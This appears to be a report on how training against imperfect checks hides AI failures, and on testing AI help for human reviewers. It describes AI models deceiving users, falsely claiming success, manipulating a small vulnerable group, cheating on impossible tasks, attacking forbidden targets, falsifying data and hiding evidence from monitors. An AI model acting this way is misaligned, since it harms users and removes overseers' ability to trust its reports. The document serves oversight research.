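On the easier tasks, training mostly does what the developer wanted. Missed failures rise a little, but they can never exceed one output in seven, because the check treats them like correct outputs and there are always six correct outputs for every missed failure. On the tasks the agent can't do, there are no correct outputs to replace the caught failures, so missed failures grow from 10% to 75%. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about AI-written research. They expect the remaining mistakes to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

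If a check rewards only success, it treats an honest admission of failure the same as a failure it catches. Training could then remove admissions along with blunders, unless the developer rewards admissions separately.

The example assumes that the agent learns nothing general from its caught failures. If punishing one kind of cheating makes an agent less likely to cheat in general, it will also reduce the number of missed failures. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

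### Blind spots, selection and concealment

When a company finds failures that its checks missed, there are three possible explanations. The failures may have always been in a blind spot, such as a kind of file that engineers never open. Training may have selected for failures that pass the check, as in the example. Or the system may be hiding them on purpose, using information about the check. Concealment is the most worrying because the system could adapt to a new check without further training.

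The company can tell these apart by comparing versions of the system on the same tasks and by changing the check.

| | Blind spot | Selection | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures in a version from before training against the check | About as common | Rarer | Could be either |
| Effect of more training against the same check | Little or none | Missed failures become more common | Could be either |
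| Effect of telling the system that the check now covers new places, without retraining | None | Usually none | Failures stop or move at once |

The last row is the most useful test for concealment. However, selection can also produce a system that behaves badly only when it sees a cue that was present in training, so the company should announce a kind of check the system has never encountered. An immediate change in behavior would still not prove that the system intends to deceive, since a reminder about checking might make it more careful. The evidence would be stronger if failures fell in the places the announcement named and rose in others.

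### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study of proxies that fail as systems improve, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings: traffic control, rules for a Covid epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained small agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true goal.

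In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting, but the average journey took much longer.

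Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as agents grew, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. One of the four measured speed only near the point where cars merge, so it left most of the road unchecked, which is the failure claim 2 describes. Pan and colleagues give the similar example of a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

The proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation in most of these cases, so a check that has tracked quality well so far may still fail with a stronger agent. A smooth trend across earlier versions may also give no warning of a sudden drop in the true reward.

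Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three methods they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The other four proxies caused no such harm. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a pilot for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and also earned a higher true score. The experiments used deliberately flawed proxies and no human evaluators, so they don't show how often ordinary checks fail in this way.

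### Manipulating one user in fifty

Language models can learn to limit their failures to situations where failure isn't penalized. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, repeatedly collecting conversations, rating them and retraining. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the settings.

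In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then added a second model to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

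This closely matches the mechanism, because the new check caught one failure while another that could pass it increased. This happened only in some settings, and filtering often reduced harmful behaviour overall.

A separate experiment tested whether failures could be concentrated among a few users. In simulated therapy conversations, most users gave the chatbot high ratings for sound advice, but some gave it high ratings for encouraging harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. The result held when the descriptions of these users didn't call them gullible.

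Standard tests barely detected these changes. Scores for sycophancy and toxic language often stayed the same after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the scores, so a developer who looked only at them would have thought the chatbot safer.

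Williams and colleagues started from a model that rarely behaved this way, so a blind spot can't explain most of the harm. Selection can explain it, but concealment is harder to rule out than a blind spot. When the researchers let the trained chatbot write private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

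All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what feedback they would give. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find a small susceptible group during training, but not how large such a group is among real users. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### False reports of success

Agents that act on a user's behalf can fail at a task and still report that they have finished it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied these false successes in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight model families. A program compared the final state of the company's database with what the customer had asked for, so how convincing the agent sounded did not affect the result.

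Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In the airline and retail settings, where only the agent could change the records, 45% and 48% of failures ended with the agent claiming success. In the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% did, and in 79% the agent admitted the problem or handed it over.

This pattern is what we would expect if failures are concentrated where nobody can see them, but Advani doesn't claim that the customer's access caused it. There was only one setting of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it may have differed in other ways. A customer who can see that nothing has changed may also say so during the conversation, correcting the agent before it makes a false claim. A better test would run the same airline tasks twice, once with customers who could look up their bookings and once with customers who couldn't.

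The labels came from a search for certain phrases in the agent's final message. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. A second test used the success or failure that agents recorded in a database, so it didn't depend on wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed tasks with such a record, the agent had recorded success. That sample excluded agents that always recorded success when they finished, regardless of the outcome.

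AI judges that read the customer-service conversations did little better than chance at finding the false successes, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Simple classifiers based on word counts did much better. But when Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of the classifiers' and judges' verdicts changed. A developer who trained an agent against such a classifier might teach the agent different wording.

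Training can also change how often a model admits failure without consistently raising or lowering the rate. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to combine four numbers to reach a target, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Depending on the run, the model solved 34% to 49% of the problems and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures.

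Tiny differences in training caused large changes in admission rates. The researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in its later practice attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

Selection doesn't explain this spread well. The average admission rate was 68% before training and 63% after, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below. The mechanism in the first part of this section needs a check that a wrong answer can pass, but here a program checked every sum exactly, so a false claim of success earned no more reward than an admission.

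The company should therefore remeasure how often its agent admits failure whenever the developer retrains it, even if its other scores haven't changed. Feng and colleagues found that the variation shrank when they penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but in the smaller models this also reduced the number of problems solved. Larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, also varied widely, but their ability varied more too, so their results are harder to interpret.

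### Tasks that nobody can do

Impossible tasks are an easy way to look for missed failures, because every claim of success is false and no expert has to supply a gold label. They also match the part of the invented example where missed failures grew most. Developers now report such tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two of these. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports that in 29% of samples the model falsely claimed to have finished. The two rates measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

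Telling a model not to cheat can reduce how often it does. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

A newer result suggests that what models learn from visible cheating can carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made up of very hard hacking problems, some of them impossible. The agent had to break into a permitted target and steal a hidden string. OpenAI planted another copy of the string in a part of the surrounding system that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden part in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved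 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

OpenAI penalised cheating on other tasks during training but reports that it didn't train on copies of this one. The drop to zero is therefore evidence against the simple form of claim 2, in which training removes only the failures it catches. But the test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

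The same card describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra sometimes broke such limits. Astra worked on simulated hacking problems where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked outside software projects, for example by offering them malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The whole test was simulated, so no real project was harmed.

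Astra's restraint on OpenAI's test therefore didn't fully carry over to a similar situation. The card gives no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on the institute's test, so it doesn't show whether Astra's training made these attacks rarer, more common or neither.

### One model, three scores

Cheating also distorts measurements of what a system can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

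| How METR scored detected cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR could also apply its usual rule only to cheating it had detected. Any cheating it missed counted as success, so a system that learned to cheat less visibly would have appeared more capable.

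### How to search

The company can look for missed failures with a small, expensive review. Suppose its agent produces 10,000 outputs a month and engineers review 4,000 of them, leaving 6,000 unchecked.

1. Draw 100 outputs at random from each group. The draw has to be random, because engineers who choose for themselves will tend to choose the outputs that already look doubtful. How best to sample when there is far too much to read is a separate problem.
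2. Give all 200 outputs an ordinary review, say ten minutes each.
3. Have other engineers, who haven't seen those verdicts, spend about two hours on each output. They should do what ordinary review leaves out, such as running the code with unusual inputs, reading the sources behind a claim or solving the task again from scratch.
4. Compare the errors that each review found in each group.

The long reviews would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one engineer's time. The results might look like this.

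| | Errors found by ordinary review | Errors found by long review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs that engineers usually review | 3 | 5 |
| 100 outputs that nobody usually reviews | 4 | 16 |

The two groups would have looked about equally good under ordinary review. The long review found about three times as many errors in the unreviewed outputs, and ordinary review would catch only a quarter of them, compared with three in five in the other group. If 16% of the unreviewed outputs are wrong, the agent produces about 960 faulty outputs a month that nobody checks. Because the sample was only 100 outputs, the true number could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,500.

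The long review has to cover both groups. If the company compared 16 errors with the 3 that ordinary review usually finds, it couldn't tell whether the difference came from looking in a new place or from looking harder.

To learn why the errors went unseen, the company needs to run an earlier version of the agent, from before its developer or the company began training it against the check, on the same 200 tasks. If that version also makes about 16 errors in the second group and ordinary review also catches four of them, the company has found a blind spot in ordinary review. If ordinary review catches ten of them instead, training has probably made the errors harder to see.

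### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the long review finds no errors in 100 unreviewed outputs. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a sample of 100 can easily miss a rare fault. With 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with finding no errors in n outputs is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 outputs this is about 3%, or up to 180 faulty outputs among the 6,000.

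The formula assumes that the long review catches every error. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 6%. The company can estimate the catch rate by planting known faults in some outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Somebody had to think of each planted fault, so this estimate is probably too high. A review that finds nothing gives no evidence about faults that no reviewer would recognise even after two hours.

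Failures that occur only with certain users or inputs are also easy to miss. If a chatbot manipulates only the 2% of users who are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. The sample needs 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the manipulation. If the company can guess which users or inputs are most at risk, it should sample those separately and more heavily.

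A large sample doesn't remove every doubt. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 simulated runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the formula, its true rate in that exact task is probably below 0.015%. Apollo still doesn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

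A fall in visible failures between versions can therefore mean that the model fails less or that its failures are harder to detect. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* disputes OpenAI's view that some of the model's better behaviour is good news, and suggests that it may be a warning sign.

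METR had raised the same concern about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors before Astra's release. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by Sol to have another copy of itself hide evidence, which is closer to concealment than anything in the experiments on selection.

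The company can check for this by repeating the long review with each new version of its agent. If ordinary review finds fewer errors than it did in the previous version but the long review finds as many as before, the agent hasn't improved and its errors have become harder to see.

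## Giving evaluators help from AI

The company now has an estimate of how many of its agent's errors get past review, and it will probably consider using a second AI system to help its engineers find them. Researchers have tested several kinds of AI help on human judges. Some made the judges more accurate overall but less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, and for a reviewer that loss outweighs the gain.

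### Sandwiching

Testing any such tool requires a task that evaluators can't judge well alone, and someone else who can check their judgments afterwards. Cotra proposed a design for such tests in a 2021 LessWrong post. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the people who supervise it and that of the experts who grade the result.

In the setup Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts use the method being tested to try to get dependable work from a model. They understand the task and want it done well, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it as people want. The non-experts can't consult experts or their writing, and they stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Only then do the experts examine the model's work and compare it with what the model does under their own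 careful supervision. In Cotra's illustration, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and they can't consult a clinician or the medical literature.

To succeed, the non-experts must come close to the experts' standard and be justified in their confidence in the result. If they fail, researchers change the method and start again. The researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, since nobody will be able to grade a system that outperforms every expert.

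Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people could only chat with the model and published answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Five people on each task answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

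| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, but not as well as the experts. They were also overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and when the combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The researchers had also left out the best performer on each task, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and the test needed people who lacked the skill. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a stronger system could expect.

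### What counts as a gain

When a person and a model together beat either one alone, it looks as if the person has caught the model's mistakes. But this can happen without anybody judging a single answer from the model. Suppose a person already knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest, and the model is right on a fraction m of any group of questions. Then

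$$\text{pair's accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,m \qquad\qquad \text{gain over the model} = k\,(1-m)$$

If a person knows 40% of the answers and a model gets 60% right, the pair gets 76% right, 16 points more than the model alone. With a model that gets 95% right, the gain shrinks to 2 points.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. If cross-examination exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have helped. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that much of the gain came from what people already knew. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

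A better test looks separately at the questions the AI gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use two quantities for this. Let Ω be the share of questions on which people are right and the AI is wrong, and R the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would score the AI's accuracy plus Ω, which is the same as the people's accuracy plus R. The most that this person could add to the better of the two is therefore

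$$\min(\Omega, R)$$

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including AI agents' plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be lying. Groups of three people, voting without help, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items (Ω), and Sonnet was right where the groups were wrong on 15.5% (R). Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Useful help would make people better at correcting the AI. Poor help teaches them to make the AI's mistakes, which shrinks Ω even if overall accuracy goes up.

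### Written critiques

A critic is a model that describes the flaws in an output. The evaluator then checks each complaint, which is usually easier than finding the fault unaided, as the Underhanded C Contest showed. Saunders and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with models that criticised their own answers, and Bowman and colleagues saw their results as further evidence that language models can help people with difficult judgements.

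The best-known critic of program code is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues summarise the result as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Engineers may still be needed, because critics also report faults that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that caught more real faults also tended to invent more.

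A hypothetical example shows the downside of this. An agent writes 1,000 scripts, of which 50 are faulty. A cautious critic catches 40 of the faulty scripts and wrongly reports faults in 10% of the sound ones. A bolder critic catches 45 but wrongly reports faults in 30% of the sound ones. The last column shows the cautious critic's results for a better agent that makes only ten errors.

| | Cautious critic | Bold critic | Cautious critic, better agent |
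|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty scripts reported | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound scripts reported | 95 | 285 | 99 |
| Share of reports that are real | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Hours to check the reports, at ten minutes each | 23 | 55 | 18 |

Any of these takes far less time than the 167 hours needed to review every script. But in the third row, more than nine complaints in ten are false, so engineers will probably start to dismiss complaints, including the real ones. This problem gets worse as the agent improves, even though the critic is as good as before. Engineers may also take the lack of a complaint as approval, although the critic missed a fifth of the faults. The company should therefore measure how engineers respond to true complaints, false complaints and no complaint.

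### Debate against a single adviser

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, often a person, decides between them. Debate can work only if true arguments have an advantage, so that a judge who hears both sides tends to choose the right answer. The full method also trains the systems to win, but simpler tests only instruct a model to argue each side.

To test whether having an opponent makes a difference, researchers compare debate with a single adviser, called a consultant. They assign the consultant the right side half the time and the wrong side half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) made this comparison and found that debate helped. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models of different strengths. Judges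 agreed with stronger consultants more often, so their accuracy fell, but in debate, more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

In the human studies from 2022 and 2023, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, according to Jain and colleagues. A debater who quotes a passage the judge hasn't read gives the judge new facts. If the judge has the same material but finds it hard, debate may not help.

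Assigning sides also makes the single adviser look worse than it would in ordinary use. A real assistant chooses the answer it considers right, and if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a version in which the adviser chose its own side, using weaker language models as judges instead of people. Adding an opponent then gave no consistent advantage. Judges did better with an opponent on questions the adviser got wrong and worse on those it got right.

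Recchia and colleagues tested something similar with 192 people, using OpenAI models from 2023. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model for as long as they liked, but half first read an argument it had written for each answer.

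People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model. Afterwards they reached 73% with the paired arguments and 69% without them, but the gap between those two could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. The paired arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, without a matching loss on the others. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

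They also read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's first guess had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. Both methods depend on the model being inconsistent, so they would work much less well on a model that had a coherent but false account or could deceive consistently.

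A company that tries debate should also test a cheaper arrangement in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, with no rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found this the strongest of the alternatives they compared with debate. If it works as well as debate, the company has no reason to pay for the rebuttals.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's help were useful. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Their AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence in that verdict.

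The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it got only 60.5% right, while the majority vote of unaided people got 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore left the other sentences to the AI and tested whether any of nine kinds of help improved people's judgement on these 280, compared with no help. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

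Only one kind of help raised accuracy significantly. People who saw the search results and chosen quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, against 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.

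Showing the reasoning and verdict as well had a stronger effect in both directions. People reached about 86% accuracy when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. A one-turn debate, which showed a full case for "accurate" beside a full case for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored it.

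The quotations were useful partly because software guaranteed that the words came from the web page, so evaluators didn't have to check whether they existed. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant or come from a bad source. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the trained model made up quotations and evaluators believed them. For code, the nearest equivalent would be a test that ran, shown with its input and output, instead of a paragraph explaining why the code is correct.

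Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the two sets of ratings came from different rounds of the study and many people took part more than once. By the final round, unaided people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. Help that works for new reviewers can therefore be useless to experienced ones, or make them less accurate.

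### A model that warns the user

The help described so far comes from systems that also answer the question. A warden is instead a separate model that watches a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and privately warns the person when it detects manipulation. It can't see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a warden with 120 people in *LLM Wardens*.

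Each person made four decisions with an AI assistant: which candidate to hire, which files a coding agent could open, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund that earned the broker a high fee. The experiment also compared people with and without a warden. The hidden-goal assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

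The assistant got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions and 19 points in the hiring decision, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people took its good advice 8.6 points less often with a warden present. In the hiring task, the warden tended to flag ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. The harm wasn't always clear, though. For example, people who were wary of giving an honest coding agent a whole folder often offered it the specific files instead, which is arguably better practice.

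Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Let a be the share of conversations in which the assistant is manipulative, and suppose that one manipulated decision costs as much as w pieces of good advice refused. The warden pays for itself when

$$35.0 \times a \times w > 8.6 \times (1-a)$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this requires manipulation in about one conversation in five. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as the other mistake, about one in 42 is enough.

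The hidden-goal assistant couldn't see the warnings and had no training against them, so a more determined manipulator might do better. Wachowiak and colleagues also don't know why the warden works. The advice may matter, or people may become more careful when something is watching. In simulations with AI models in place of people, telling the target to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens. Before buying a second system, the company could try telling its engineers at the start of each review that the agent may be wrong in ways that look right.

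### Help that makes people agree with the AI

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right. Both could make a reviewing tool falsely reassuring, and Recchia and colleagues designed their second study to look for this effect in more careful participants.

They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions from the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their first impression, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Before the study, experts had reviewed the lists for questions GPT-4 answered wrong and judged that each had at least one point likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

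The lists didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% right, and the others got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting them all without any research would have worked about as well. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research across the study.

Earlier work on people and AI makes this result less surprising. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Recchia and colleagues report that, in these experiments, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Pairs tended to do worse than their better member on tasks that involved making a decision, and better on tasks that involved creating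 something. They also tended to beat both members when the person was stronger, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Reviewing an agent's work is a decision, and the company is worried about the case where the agent is stronger, so both unfavourable conditions apply.

The experiments behind that average mostly used older and narrower systems. Two trials from 2026 used newer language models, and in both, help worked better when the AI was right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared answers from more than 420 people with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model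 was right and only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into parts and give people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy on questions that divide naturally, such as those that require looking up several separate facts. It did not help people spot deception. When a conversation showed an AI that might be deceiving a user about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was being deceptive.

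Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both methods. They showed three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people would have less reason to defer to its top-ranked answer. Results were still poor on questions the AI got wrong.

| Accuracy of groups of three people | No help | Three candidate answers | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
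| Questions the AI got wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Spotting detailed unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Splitting tasks into parts raised overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The share of unsafe plans that got past them rose from about 10% to 15% or more (third row). A company that looked only at the first row might adopt the method without noticing this. When the AI's top choice was wrong but the right answer was on the list, people rarely chose the right answer. They did so only 11% of the time on one set of conversations in which a model might be lying.

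Shi and colleagues warn that their study compared groups of ratings and doesn't establish that the help caused the differences. The assistants also had no web search on two of the eight sets of questions, although the AI they were compared with did. The studies by Jain, Xu and Shi aren't fully independent, since Rishub Jain helped lead all three. Still, the same problem appeared with different models and tasks. In the latest study, evaluators were more likely to make an AI's mistakes when they had seen its candidate answers.

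### Keeping the two verdicts apart

A company could avoid this influence by having its engineers and the reviewing tool judge separately, then choosing whose verdict to use. This worked with Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker because its confidence was low on the sentences it got wrong. Combining its verdicts with those of people who had no AI help was 1.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone.

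The gain was much smaller elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' study, combining separate verdicts added 0.4 points to the model's 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and on the deception questions the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two judges.

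It is still worth collecting verdicts that evaluators reach without the AI's help. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people work less well with an AI that gives its answer before they have tried the problem, and Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice. If engineers record a verdict before seeing the tool's comments, the company learns how often the tool changes their minds and whether the new verdicts are better.

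### Testing a tool before relying on it

The company can run its own version of sandwiching. Its ordinary engineers are the non-experts, the agent and the reviewing tool supply the AI's knowledge, and specialists provide the grades by checking the outputs at length. The company should randomly assign outputs to engineers working alone, the tool working alone, and engineers with the tool. If engineers with the tool do no better than the tool alone, they are probably deferring to it.

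The main results are the false acceptance rate with and without the tool and the share of correct outputs that engineers reject. The company should report the false acceptance rate separately for errors that the tool misses. These errors are scarce. If a tool finds four faults in five, then in a test with 114 wrong outputs, only about 23 show what engineers do when the tool reports nothing. The specialists can look for more by running the tool over outputs they already know to be wrong.

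The results should also include reviewing time, since Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time didn't consistently make people more accurate. The test should run again once the engineers are used to the tool, because the form of help that worked best in Jain and colleagues' study had stopped working by the time people were good at the task. The participants in most of these studies were members of the public or freelancers, so professional reviewers may use the same help differently.

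The table gives the results with people as judges. Gains are in percentage points over people without that help, unless it says otherwise.

| Kind of help | What it needs | Measured gain in accuracy | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation with the model | A model that knows things the evaluator doesn't | 18 on exam questions and 28 on timed stories in Bowman and colleagues; 4 below the model alone in Recchia and colleagues | People accept confident false claims |
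| Written critiques | A critic with few false reports, and time to check each one | CriticGPT beat individual people, but people with CriticGPT didn't beat it | Invented faults |
| Arguments for both answers | Debaters who know more than the judge, and true arguments that persuade better | No significant overall gain in Recchia and colleagues or Jain and colleagues | People ignore both sides, or believe the better arguer |
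| Search results and exact quotations | Sources that software can quote reliably | 4 on sentences the AI was unsure of, and no significant gain after practice (Jain and colleagues) | Quotations that are irrelevant or one-sided |
| The AI's reasoning and verdict | An AI that is nearly always right | No significant gain, and a loss after practice (Jain and colleagues) | People adopt the AI's mistakes |
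| Several candidate answers | The right answer on the list | 10 where the AI was unsure (Xu and colleagues); a loss of 1 in Shi and colleagues | People overlook the right answer when it isn't the AI's favourite |
| Task split into parts | A task whose parts can be judged separately | 2 overall in Shi and colleagues; none on deception in Xu and colleagues | The question that matters isn't among the parts |
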